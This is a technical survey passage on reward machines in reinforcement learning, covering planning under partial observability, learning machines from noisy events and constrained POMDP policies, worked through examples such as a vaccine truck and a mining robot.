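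### From reward formulas to reward machines

Research on this problem began in planning. *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), defined a decision process with non-Markovian rewards as an MDP whose reward may depend on all the states so far. The designer assigns a number to each of a list of formulas, and the reward at a step is the sum of the numbers for the formulas that are true at that step. Bacchus and colleagues chose a logic of the past, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", because an agent should earn rewards for what has already happened.

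They also showed that "achieve G" can mean many different things. The formula G rewards the agent at every step at which G is true, which encourages it to keep G true. "G, and not previously once G" rewards it only the first time. Another formula gives a reward at most once every k steps. For a robot that responds to commands, a designer can give r_1 if G follows the command within one step, r_2 if it follows within two, and r_3 if it follows within three. These rewards add up, so the robot receives r_1 + r_2 + r_3 for a response after one step, r_2 + r_3 after two, and r_3 after three.

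Formulas about the past are easier to convert because the steps they describe have already happened, so each part is already true or false. For example, "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true one step ago, so one stored bit is enough to track it. A formula with n parts needs at most n bits, or 2^n machine states, so the machine's size is at most singly rather than doubly exponential in n.

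Thiébaux and colleagues wrote the first software for solving decision problems with non-Markovian rewards and used it to compare ways of translating them into MDPs. In their smallest example, an agent moves between two states and earns a reward only the first time it reaches one of them. The equivalent MDP has four states, because each original state needs one copy for the time up to the first visit and another for afterwards. Their own translation builds this larger model while searching for a plan, so it leaves out parts that the search never reaches. They wrote rewards in a temporal logic about the future, in which a dollar sign means "the agent receives the reward now". The software came second in the hand-coded track of the first international competition in probabilistic planning, although the problems there had ordinary rewards. It used rules, also written in temporal logic, to exclude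 some plans from its search.

Brafman and colleagues object that many formulas with the dollar sign do not describe any reasonable reward. They returned to a standard logic and used an extension by De Giacomo and Vardi that adds regular expressions. The extension can describe procedures. Suppose a doctor should check a patient and then update the record, as many times as needed, and upload the records from time to time and always at the end. With a semicolon for "followed by" and a star for "any number of times", the pattern is

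((check; update)*; upload)*

Ordinary temporal logic needs five separate conditions for this. It also cannot express some patterns, such as "the sequence has an even number of steps", which a machine that alternates between two states can easily check. The extended logic can express exactly what finite machines can, and the worst-case size is no larger than before.

Brafman and colleagues convert each formula into its own machine and run the machines side by side. They prove that if every machine is as small as possible, no two states of the combined machine are interchangeable, so a designer can add a new formula without rebuilding the rest. This guarantee doesn't account for the environment. If a robot has entered a room from which it can never reach the office, its earlier actions no longer affect a reward for reaching the office, but the machine still keeps track of them.

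In 2018 Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in their present form, for agents that learn by trial and error. Designers could now write the machine directly, with different rewards at different stages, or translate it from a logical formula. Their longer paper, *Reward Machines*, argues that someone has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. For example, reaching the office without coffee teaches an agent nothing useful about getting coffee, but an agent that can see the machine can use that experience to learn the route to the office for when it has coffee.

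### Noisy payments

The machines described so far give a fixed reward for each combination of machine state and label, but in practice the reward may vary. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022) use a mining game in which an agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then take the ore to market without stepping into a trap. The reward for the ore depends on its purity and the day's prices. Their stochastic reward machine therefore outputs a probability distribution instead of a number, and the reward is drawn from it.

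This changes very little for planning with a known machine. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policy. If the clinic paid anything from 0.8 to 1.2 for a good delivery, for reasons unrelated to the truck, the controller could treat the payment as its average, 1.

Noise makes it harder for the agent to work out the machine from the rewards it receives. The same sequence of labels can bring a reward of 0.95 in one run and 1.05 in the next, which no ordinary machine can reproduce. Corazza and colleagues search for the smallest machine whose average rewards are all within a known margin of the rewards received. In the mining game, their method found the optimal policy sooner than a simpler one that replayed each unexplained run 20 times and averaged the results. A method designed for noise-free rewards kept building larger machines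 until it ran out of time. In a farming game, where the same run seldom happens twice, the replaying method got stuck trying to collect five samples of each. Without noise, all three methods did equally well in both games.

The new method requires a known upper bound on the noise. It also assumes that the noise never makes two different average rewards indistinguishable, which seems reasonable for a sensor with a known error but less so for market prices.

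### Numerical conditions

A label such as "hot" requires someone to decide beforehand what temperature counts as hot and to write a labelling function that checks for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the labels with numerical conditions on the machine's transitions. For example, the truck's machine could change state when temperature ≥ 8.

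In the experiments, a robot had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. An agent given the machine performed exactly as well as one given an ordinary reward machine and labels, and on a grid it reached the highest possible score. An agent that used only its current position did worse. So did a neural network that received the last 100 positions, even though these should have contained all the information it needed. When positions could be any real numbers, the agents with machines did well but not optimally.

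The agent could also learn the numerical conditions, given only their general form, such as "x is between two unknown values". On the grid it again reached the highest score. In the continuous version the machine it learned was very nearly right, with the edges of one office placed up to 0.002 units from their true position.

Krug and Neider acknowledge that replacing each condition with a label would give an ordinary reward machine with the same behaviour. The symbolic version therefore saves the designer work but cannot express more tasks when the conditions are known. A condition can compare the current temperature with a limit, but the machine cannot keep an exact running total, such as the heat the vials have absorbed, because it has finitely many states. The experiments assume that the agent sees the state, whereas the truck's controller would have to estimate whether "temperature ≥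 8" was true.

Zhou and Li's earlier type of symbolic reward machine lets the conditions and rewards depend on the whole trajectory. Krug and Neider object that this makes the machine unnecessary in principle, since the reward function could do everything by itself.

### Counting without a limit

A finite machine can count up to a fixed limit. If five hot hours spoil the vaccine, six states are enough, one for each count from zero to four and one for "five or more". If every hot hour up to a hundred lowers the vaccine's value, the machine needs 101 states. It cannot keep a count with no upper limit, such as the number of unanswered requests when each person wants their own cup. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a reward for taking equally many steps to the left and to the right, which a finite machine cannot represent for the same reason.

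A counter solves this. For the coffee robot, the counter goes up by one with each request and down by one with each cup, and the machine gives the reward at the end if the counter is at zero. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends reward machines in this way. Other tasks need a stack, a memory that adds and removes items only at the top. A machine with a stack, called a pushdown machine, can check that a robot has put back any number of boxes in the reverse of the order it took them.

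The product construction still works, with the counter or stack as part of the state, and the reward is still Markovian. But the product has infinitely many states, so methods that need a finite list of states no longer apply directly. The machine also becomes harder to check. A designer can follow a finite machine's transitions to find out whether any sequence of labels leads to a reward, but no general method can do this for machines with two unlimited counters, because they can carry out any computation.

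### Runs that never end

Some goals never end, such as "always eventually visit the depot" on an endless patrol. The agent may stop visiting the depot later, so no finite part of the patrol can show that it has achieved the goal, and no machine can give a reward at the moment of success. A Büchi automaton, the best-known kind of automaton on infinite sequences, accepts a sequence if reading it takes the automaton through certain states infinitely often. One can combine such an automaton with a POMDP in the same way as a reward machine and look for the policy with the highest probability of acceptance. Conditions such as "from some point on, the hold is always cold" need either a more complicated acceptance test or a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input. Translating a formula into a deterministic automaton can again cause a double exponential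 increase in size.

A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for each pass through an accepting state of the automaton can favour the wrong behaviour when future rewards are discounted. Suppose one route lets the agent spend its first ten hours at the depot but then shuts it out forever, while another brings it back every third hour forever. With γ = 0.9, the first route is worth 6.5 and the second only 3.0, so the agent chooses the first, which fails the task. With γ = 0.99, the values are 9.6 and 33, and it chooses correctly. But if the second route returned to the depot only once every 1,000 hours, the agent would choose the first even with γ = 0.99.

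## Keeping track of the task when observations are incomplete

An agent that sees the full state of its environment can always work out which state a reward machine is in. An agent that sees only part of the environment can also do this if its observations reveal every event, and it can then use the machine as a memory. In other tasks, such as the vaccine truck's, the agent is unsure which events have happened and has to estimate the machine's state.

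### Three machines for one reward

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie et al., 2021) assumes that the agent can read the events. In its main example, a hallway connects an orange, a green and a blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. Pressing the button while a cookie is still out replaces it with a new one, again placed at random.

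The labelling function in this task takes two successive observations and the action between them, so the agent can compute it without knowing the hidden state. The events indicate which room the agent is in, whether it sees a cookie, whether it has just pressed the button, and whether it has just eaten a cookie.

Eating a cookie earns a reward of 1 regardless of what happened before, so a reward machine with one state can produce the reward. But the agent needs memory to earn much of it, because the hallway looks the same whether there is a cookie in the green room, in the blue room or in neither. Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three reward machines that all give this reward.

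| Number of states | What the states record | Best policy with this machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | does the same thing every time it is at the same spot in the hallway |
| 3 | press the button next, try the blue room next, or try the green room next | optimal |
| 4 | no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, or a cookie in the blue room | optimal |

The three-state machine has to merge some situations that the four-state machine separates. This does no harm as long as the agent always tries the blue room first.

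Different criteria lead to different machines. Methods for learning finite machines usually look for the smallest one that reproduces the data, here the one-state machine. One could instead look for the machine whose best policy earns the most reward, but that requires finding the best policy for every candidate. Toro Icarte and colleagues look for a machine that predicts what the agent will see next, which leads to the four-state machine.

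### Perfect reward machines

A reward machine is perfect if, once the agent knows the machine's state u_t and the latest observation, the rest of the history doesn't improve its predictions:

P(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_1, a_1, …, o_t, a_t) = P(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_t, u_t, a_t)

This condition must hold for every history that any policy can produce, and the four-state machine meets it. For example, the chance of finding a cookie in the green room is 0 if there is no cookie, 1/2 if it could be in either room, and 1 or 0 once the agent knows where it is.

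Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, with a perfect machine, the best policy based only on the current observation o_t and machine state u_t is also the best policy based on whole histories. The pair (o_t, u_t) behaves like the state of an ordinary MDP, because the pair and the action fix the probabilities of the next observation and the reward, and the next observation then determines the next machine state. The agent can therefore use the pair instead of a belief to choose its actions.

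The other theorem is that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. The proof gives the machine one state for each reachable belief and one event for each combination of action and observation, so the machine can follow every belief update. With a cruder set of events, a perfect machine may not exist.

The truck shows how demanding perfection can be. After c cold readings and h hot ones, the probability that the hold was never hot is

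(81/82)^c · (1/2)^h

which is different for every combination of c and h. If trips can be of any length, there are infinitely many such values, and no finite machine that reads the sensor can be perfect. Yet the best policy needs little memory. On trips longer than an hour, the controller should deliver only if it has had no hot readings and at most 56 cold ones, since (81/82)^57 is just below one half. A machine with 58 states can keep track of that. So a perfect machine guarantees that the agent can behave optimally, but an imperfect one may be enough.

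### Finding the machine from experience

One way to look for a perfect machine is to fit a full model of the next observation for each candidate, which is expensive when the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues predict only the next label. For a machine state u and a label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that ever came next in the recorded runs. The search looks for the machine with the lowest total cost

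Σ log |N(u_t, σ_t)|

over all the steps of all the runs, among machines with at most a chosen number of states.

In the cookie example, suppose each stay in the hallway counts as one step. The agent may next be in the orange room, in the green room with or without a cookie, or in the blue room with or without a cookie. With a one-state machine, all five labels remain possible, so each stay adds log 5, or about 1.61, to the total that the search minimises. When the four-state machine records that the cookie is in the green room, only three labels can follow, and the stay adds log 3, or about 1.10. The search therefore favours machines that keep track of the cookie, even though the reward does not require it.

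With unlimited data from a policy that tries every action everywhere, a perfect machine minimises the search objective, but an imperfect one may do so too. In one example, a hidden force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up towards a cookie, and a button switches the force off. The agent should press the button, and a perfect machine records whether it has. But the agent can occasionally reach the cookie even with the force on, so the same labels can follow whether the force is on or off. Recording the button press therefore doesn't improve the objective, and the search may leave it out.

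The number of possible machines is enormous. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared four search methods on 120 problems, with ten minutes for each. The most successful was a simple local search, which starts from a random machine, repeatedly makes the best change to a single transition, and restarts from another random machine when no change helps. It found the best machine, or tied for it, on 85 problems. Two commercial solvers that can prove a solution optimal did so on 60 and 38, mostly with smaller sets of data. With a million steps of experience, the local search took less than two and a half minutes on a large desktop processor.

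In the full method, the agent first takes 200,000 random steps, and the search finds a machine with at most ten states. The agent then learns a policy based on the observation and the machine's state. Whenever a label appears that the machine had ruled out, the method adds the run to its data and searches again. If it finds a better machine, the agent has to relearn its policy from scratch.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on the cookie task and two others with the same layout. In one, a sign in the orange room shows which symbol the agent must touch elsewhere. In the other, the agent must find two keys to open two doors, and it can carry only one key at a time. They compared the method with A3C, PPO and ACER, three standard learning methods, each using an LSTM, a type of neural network that updates an internal memory at every step. A fourth method, DDQN, received the last ten observations,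 enough to cover any walk from one room to another. All four also received the event labels.

The agents with learned machines reached the optimal policy in the cookie task and came close in the symbol task. The other agents did better than random but made little progress on any task. The comparison favoured these agents, because it used the median of 30 runs for the agents with learned machines but the best of 30 runs for A3C, PPO and ACER, and the best of five for DDQN.

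A variant of the method reuses each experience to train the policies for several machine states at once. It learned faster and did considerably better in the task with two keys, but it was less stable when the search found poor machines. Reuse can also mislead the agent, because what happens in one machine state may be impossible in another. For example, the agent can't find a cookie in the green room when there is no cookie. The variant therefore skips any machine state whose set N does not contain the label. Skipping states does not help with the hidden force, which changes only how likely outcomes are.

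These are strong results for small tasks, but the designers supplied a good deal of knowledge by choosing the events. The agent only had to discover how to combine cookies and buttons, not that they matter. The method also assumes that the event detectors never make mistakes.

### What the reward teaches a neural network to remember

The LSTMs received the same labels and still failed, possibly because the cookie reward gives a network little guidance on what to remember. Even a machine with no memory can produce that reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) studied this problem in other tasks in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They call a reward structurally sparse if some machine that reads observations gives every policy the right expected return without being perfect, or if no machine can give the right returns. The cookie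 reward is structurally sparse because the machine with one state produces it.

In one of their tasks, the agent must find an invisible path to a goal it can see. A step off the path sends it back to the start, and the path stays the same until the run ends. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal. It has to remember which steps were safe, but again a machine with one state can produce the reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained five networks with memory and one without, ten times in each setting. They also tested an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for observations that are new in the current run. The table gives the share of test runs in which the agent reached the goal.

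| Network | Goal reward only | With exploration bonus | Extra reward for progress along the path | Extra reward for returning to known squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

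The bonus helped some networks far more than others, and it made the network without memory worse, since that network could not use what it had found. Rewarding progress along the path helped every network with memory, while rewarding returns to known squares made them all worse. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that what an agent is rewarded for matters more than how often it is rewarded. The comparison is slightly imperfect because each reward for a return was 128 times smaller than a reward for progress, so that collecting them could never be better than reaching the goal.

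Another task needs only one bit of memory. The agent must look at an object near the start and choose the matching one at a distant junction. Without the bonus, the GRU, the LSTM and the RetNet chose correctly about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. With it, they chose correctly in 92, 98 and 91 per cent of runs, respectively. The bonus made no real difference in a third task, in which the agent sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse. The agent's actions do not affect which symbols it sees, so it has nothing to explore.

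In the junction task, the failing agents may have had trouble using a memory rather than forming one. Malegaonkar and colleagues could usually identify the object an agent had seen by examining the internal state of its GRU or LSTM. This is evidence that the information was available, but the agents had not learned to use it. The same was possible with untrained networks, so the result does not show that the networks had learned to keep the information.

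Learning a reward machine avoids part of this problem because the search selects what to remember based on label prediction. It can find a useful memory before the agent has earned much reward. However, it may also use memory to track events that are predictable but irrelevant to the task.

### When the events are uncertain

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that cannot be sure which events have occurred. In its simplest example, a mining robot on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. The robot always knows its position, but it can't tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. It has only an estimate, for each cell, of the probability that digging there yields gold. Four cells on the far side of the grid contain gold. Two nearer cells contain only pyrite, but the robot gives one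 of them a 0.6 probability of yielding gold.

In general, Li and colleagues give the agent an estimator that takes the history and returns information about the events. The estimator could be a sensor, a trained neural network or a rule of thumb. It may be wrong. The agent receives the true rewards during training, but afterwards it has to act without them or the true labels.

The paper proves that this is still a POMDP, namely the product POMDP from the previous section. The estimator is not part of it, because its output depends only on the history, which the agent already has. A better estimator can make a good policy easier to learn, but it can't change which policy is best.

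Access to the true labels can raise the best expected score when part of the state is hidden, because the labels may reveal the hidden part. If the agent sees the full state, the labels add no information, because they depend only on states and actions it has already seen. Suppose the truck's controller learned at the end of each hour whether the hold had been hot. On the two-hour trip, it would know for certain whether the first hour had been hot when it chose between delivering and discarding the load. After a hot reading and then a cold one, a controller with only the readings should discard the load. But if the label showed that the first reading was a false alarm, delivering would be worth 0.98. Over all trips, the labels would raise the best expected score from 0.64 to 0.72.

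By this test the mining robot sees the full state, since its position and action determine whether it digs up gold. The best policy is to dig in a cell that has gold. The robot is uncertain about the labelling function, but training on true rewards could in principle remove that uncertainty. The truck's controller knows the labelling function but is uncertain about the temperature, which no amount of training would let it see.

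### Three ways to estimate the machine's state

Li and colleagues give the policy an estimate of the machine's state along with the history, so it doesn't have to infer the task's progress by itself. They compare three ways of making the estimate.

The naive method takes the most likely label at each step and runs the machine as if that label were correct. When the robot digs in the pyrite cell after estimating a 0.6 probability that the cell holds gold, the machine moves to "has gold", and from then on the robot acts as if it certainly had gold.

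Independent belief updating keeps a probability b(u) for each machine state. If q(σ) is the estimated probability of label σ at the current step, the new probabilities are

b'(u') = Σ b(u) q(σ)

where the sum runs over all pairs (u, σ) for which δ_u(u, σ) = u'. This expresses uncertainty, but it treats the errors at different steps as unrelated. Suppose the robot digs three times in a cell to which it gives a probability of 0.3. The update raises the probability that it has gold to 0.3, then to 0.51, and then to

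1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

The correct probability is 0.3 throughout, because the cell either always yields gold or never does. The robot would become almost certain that it had gold if it dug in one place enough times.

On a small grid, counting only the first dig in each cell can fix this. The fix is harder to apply when the observations are camera images, because the agent may never see the same image twice, and the estimator may make the same mistake on all similar images.

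The third method, which Li and colleagues call temporal dependency modelling, avoids the problem by training a network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history. With enough examples, the network can learn that a second dig in the same place adds nothing.

In the truck's original model, independent updating gives exactly the right probabilities, because the temperatures in different hours are independent. Now suppose the temperature never changes during a trip, and that one trip in ten is hot throughout. After a hot reading, the probability that the hold has been hot is 0.5. If the next reading is cold, the two readings cancel out and the probability should fall back to 0.1. Independent updating instead raises it to

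0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The machine has no transition out of "has been hot", so the estimate can never fall, whatever label probabilities the update receives. The previous section's exact belief over pairs avoids this problem because it captures how the past and the present temperature are related, but computing it requires a known model.

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if it gives the correct probabilities when its estimator is as good as possible. All three methods are consistent when the agent sees the full state, but only direct prediction is certain to be consistent when it doesn't. The naive method can fail because it can't express a probability of one half, and independent updating can fail because it can't revise its estimates of past events.

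### What the agents did

Li and colleagues tested the methods on the mining task and three larger ones, comparing them with an agent that received the true labels and another that had a memory but no information about the machine. Direct prediction did about as well as the agent with the true labels in all four tasks, while the agent with only a memory made little progress in any. The other two methods' results varied by task, and their failures resulted from how they make their estimates.

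In the mining task, the naive agent usually dug in the nearby pyrite cell and then went straight to the depot. The agent with independent updating dug repeatedly in the same cells. It estimates an action's value by averaging over machine states, weighted by its belief, so each dig raised its estimate of the value of going to the depot. The agent with direct prediction dug in several different cells.

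In the traffic task, an agent must drive along a road to collect a package and return home. If it runs a red light, it receives a penalty when it gets home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation". The naive agent learned to reverse through the junction, sometimes on red. The other two methods can represent the risk, and their agents waited for green.

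In the kitchen task, the agent must leave a house with three chores done. Each chore has a probability of 1/3 of being done already, but the agent can't check without entering the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step outside the kitchen as a new chance that the chore is done. After ten steps, the estimate for each chore is

1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.98

and the agent often wandered around outside and never went in. The naive agent did well here, but only because its error was harmless. It assumed that no chore was done, and so it went to look.

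All three methods worked in the last task, in which a robot must touch a pillar of a named colour. The naive and independent estimates were poor on runs with random movements, but errors were most common when the robot was almost touching a pillar, and the trained agents could avoid these errors by driving closer. So an agent can sometimes compensate for poor estimates by avoiding the situations that produce them.

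The good results for direct prediction required a lot of labelled data. For each of the three larger tasks, the researchers trained the estimators on 2,000 random runs (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps) with the true labels and machine states attached. The agent with only a memory had to learn from rewards alone, so its failure doesn't show that a network with the same extra data would also fail. Li and colleagues also warn that some machine transitions may be too rare in practice for a network to learn to predict. Direct prediction also needs a new network for each new task, whereas an estimator of events can serve many machines. In the traffic task, GPT-4o, a general model that reads images, estimated the events almost as well as a network trained for the purpose.

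### Learning a machine from noisy events

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, study an agent that has to learn a reward machine while its event detectors make mistakes. The agent sees the state of the environment and always knows whether a run ended in success or failure.

Mistakes matter even with good sensors, because most events are rare. Suppose an office has 108 squares, two of them with coffee machines, and a coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 0.65, because the other 106 squares give many more chances for a false alarm.

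Parac and colleagues turn each recorded run into ten possible sequences of labels, drawn at random according to the estimated probabilities. A logic-programming system then looks for the machine with the lowest total of its size plus a penalty for each sequence it gets wrong. The penalty is larger for sequences that came up more often, so the system can ignore an unlikely one if fitting it would make the machine more complicated. Requiring the machine to fit every recorded run would build the sensor's mistakes into it.

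Once the agent is good at the task, it repeats much the same run every time, and valid alternatives become so rare that they look like noise. The method therefore also generates sequences from the current machine and adds them to the data with a lower weight.

The agent also needs a different rule for when to learn a new machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues search for a new one as soon as the agent observes something that is impossible under the current machine, but with noisy sensors that observation may be wrong. Parac and colleagues compare the machine's predictions with the outcomes that the agent knows for certain. They search again when the average of −log p exceeds 0.6, where p is the probability that the machine assigned to a run's actual outcome.

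Parac and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in a simulated office and three in which the agent must touch moving balls of different colours, usually in a set order. In the main experiments, the sensor for the first event in the task made correct detections with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. The agents with learned machines eventually did about as well as agents with a correct machine written by hand, though they often took longer. The exception was visiting four places in order, where results fell when that probability was 0.8, mainly because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that ignores noise did well in most tasks with perfect sensors, but much worse with noisy ones. An LSTM trained with PPO solved none of the office tasks and two of the three ball tasks.

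When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct one. The method estimates the machine's state by independent updating. At every step, it assigns a small probability to the agent having just found coffee and the office, and these probabilities add up until the task seems complete and the run ends. The mining robot's estimate drifted upwards in the same way. This probability happened to build up more slowly with the learned machine, which partly offset the error. So a correct description of the task can give worse results than an incorrect one if the agent tracks its progress badly.

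Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, and neither the learned machine nor the correct one reached full performance with them. This may be partly because a classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same observation, so looking again doesn't correct a mistake.

Longer tasks are also harder to learn. When detections were right 80 per cent of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five. Even if false alarms are the only errors, and are independent, the chance that five detections in a row are all correct is about 33 per cent (0.8^5). The learner therefore has few correct examples of the whole task.

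## Computing the best behaviour from a known model

The mining robot misjudged its progress because it used a shortcut to estimate the reward machine's state. An agent that knows its environment, its sensor and the reward machine can instead keep an exact belief over pairs of hidden state and machine state, and choose its actions from that belief. Computing the best actions is easy for the vaccine truck but can be impossible in general.

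### The truck's delivery threshold

In the truck's product POMDP, the vaccine is still good in only one pair, "cold now, never hot before". Let n_t be the belief in that pair after t readings. The vaccine is good after hour t only if it was good an hour earlier and the hold stayed cold, so Bayes' rule gives

n_t = n_{t−1} · T(cold, a, cold) · O(cold, o_t) / P(o_t | h_{t−1}, a)

starting from n_0 = 1. The probability that the vaccine has ever been hot is 1 − n_t.

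For the original truck, this reduces to the formula in the previous section, where each cold reading multiplies n by 81/82 and each hot one multiplies it by 1/2. Delivering is worth 2n − 1, so the controller should deliver when n is above one half.

If delivering spoiled vaccine scores −L instead of −1, the threshold becomes L/(1 + L). With L = 5 it is 5/6, and the controller should discard the load after 15 hours even if every reading was cold.

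The denominator in the recursion depends on the whole belief, which matters when the temperature persists. Suppose a hot hour follows a hot one with probability 0.8 and a cold one with probability 0.05. After a hot first reading, n is 0.5. A cold second reading then has probability 0.56, and it raises n to

0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 / 0.56 ≈ 0.76

The controller should now deliver, whereas in the original truck it should discard after the same two readings. A hold that was hot in the first hour would probably still be hot, so the cold reading is evidence about the past as well as the present.

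### A maximum of linear functions

A planner finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, as in the first section but with beliefs over pairs. At the end of the original truck's trip, discarding is worth 0 and delivering is worth 2n − 1. Both are straight lines in n, and the best value is the higher of the two.

An hour earlier, the controller can only drive on, but it can plan what to do after each possible reading. If n is the probability that the vaccine is still good, the four plans have the following values.

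| Plan for the next reading | Expected score |
|---|---|
| discard whatever it is | 0 |
| deliver only if it is cold | 1.62n − 0.82 |
| deliver only if it is hot | 0.18n − 0.18 |
| deliver whatever it is | 1.8n − 1 |

The last two lines are never above both of the others for n from 0 to 1, so the planner can drop them. On the two-hour trip, a cold first reading makes n = 81/82, and the second plan is worth 0.78. After a hot first reading, the same plan is worth −0.01, so the controller should discard whatever comes next. The average is 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64, which matches the best score found earlier.

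The same pattern holds further back. With k readings still to come, the value is the larger of 0 and

2 · 0.81^k · n − 0.82^k

At loading, a ten-hour trip is therefore worth about 0.11, and a trip of 57 hours or more is worth nothing.

In any product POMDP, a plan has some expected return α(s, u) from each pair (s, u). Its value is the average of these returns weighted by the belief, which is a linear function:

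Σ b(s, u) α(s, u)

The best value is the maximum of these functions over all plans. Planners call the list of numbers α(s, u) an alpha vector.

Exact planning works backwards, computing the vectors for each step from all the useful vectors for the step after it. If there are N vectors and |O| possible observations, each action gives N^|O| combinations, one for each way of assigning a later plan to each observation. With one action and two observations, 2 vectors become 4, then 16, 256, 65,536 and, at the fifth step, more than 4 billion. Dropping useless vectors keeps the number at two throughout in the truck example. It usually helps less, and *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the exponential growth in vectors makes exact planning infeasible for large problems.

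### Approximate solvers

QMDP, an approximation that takes little compute, assumes that the agent will see the full state after its next step. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) explains that the result is an upper bound on the true value. For the two-hour trip, QMDP gives 0.81, the probability that both hours are cold, whereas the true value is 0.64. QMDP also assigns no value to gathering information, because it assumes the agent is about to receive that information anyway.

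Point-based methods choose a finite set of beliefs and keep only the vectors that are best for at least one of them. SARSOP, a widely used point-based solver, concentrates on beliefs that a good policy could reach from the starting belief. It maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value and can stop when they are close enough.

Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, used SARSOP to find policies that satisfy temporal-logic formulas. The reward is 1 for success, so the solver's bounds on the value are bounds on the probability of success. In one task, a robot has to bring a good rock to an exit without picking up a bad one. With 12,545 hidden states, the solver found the best probability to within 0.001 in 87 seconds. In another, a drone has to reach a corner without being detected by a ground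 agent that it can see only from nearby. This task has only 2,402 states, but the solver ran for three and a half hours and hit its memory limit before reaching the target precision. The smaller task is harder because the drone's belief is spread over many possible positions of the ground agent, so the number of states alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

For problems with very large state spaces, *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) replaces the vectors with neural networks. Online planners such as POMCP instead compute only the next action. POMCP samples hidden states from the current belief, simulates what could follow, and averages the returns. It needs a simulator rather than tables of probabilities, and the simulator can also track the machine state. The averages can be unreliable when the problem has many hidden variables. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional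 POMDPs* (2026) explains that the planner then needs far more simulations, especially for long tasks.

### Reward subject to a temporal-logic constraint

Kalagarla and colleagues seek the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a formula with at least a given probability, say 0.9. They first turn the formula into a finite machine and build the product POMDP. Let J(μ) be the expected reward of policy μ and P(μ) the probability that it satisfies the formula. They then combine the two in a Lagrangian,

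L(μ, λ) = J(μ) + λ [P(μ) − 0.9]

where the multiplier λ is a price, zero or more, on satisfying the formula. For a fixed λ, the term −0.9λ is the same for every policy. Maximising L is therefore an ordinary POMDP problem with an extra reward of λ for ending in an accepting state of the machine.

The right λ is unknown, so the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Solve the POMDP for the current λ, using SARSOP.
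2. Estimate P(μ) for the resulting policy by simulating it.
3. Lower λ if P(μ) is above 0.9 and raise it if P(μ) is below.

In the third step, the algorithm multiplies λ by exp(−η [P(μ) − 0.9]), where η is the step size, and rescales the result to keep it below a cap B. After K rounds there are K policies, and the agent picks one at random before each run.

The two roads from the earlier example show why the method keeps all the policies. When the multiplier λ is below 10, the solver picks the direct road, which spoils 20 per cent of loads. When λ is above 10, it picks the long road, which spoils none. The direct road falls short of the required 0.9 by as much as the long road exceeds it, so λ stays near 10 and the solver picks each road about half the time. The average of these choices is the coin policy, which is the best policy under the constraint.

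Kalagarla and colleagues prove that, with an exact solver and exact estimates of P(μ), the final policy's expected reward is within

ε = 2B √(2 ln 3 / K)

of the best possible under the constraint. Its probability of satisfying the formula falls short by at most (J_max − J* + ε)/B, where J* is the best reward under the constraint and J_max the best without it. (If there is also a constraint on a second reward, ε may be larger.) Errors in the solver and the simulations add to ε.

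These guarantees are weak at the settings used in the experiments. With K = 100 and B = 5, ε is about 1.5, which is more than the total reward the agents earned. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 22,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a POMDP. The theorem also requires η to be about 0.015 here, but the experiments used 2. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured results, which are good.

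In one experiment, a robot on a grid is unsure of its position and sometimes moves in the wrong direction. It must reach place a or place b, and if it goes to b, it must then reach c without passing through d.

| Required probability | Achieved with B = 5 | Reward | Achieved with B = 500 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.33 | 0.52 | 1.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

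Across five different environments, the policies missed the required probability in three, by at most 0.04.

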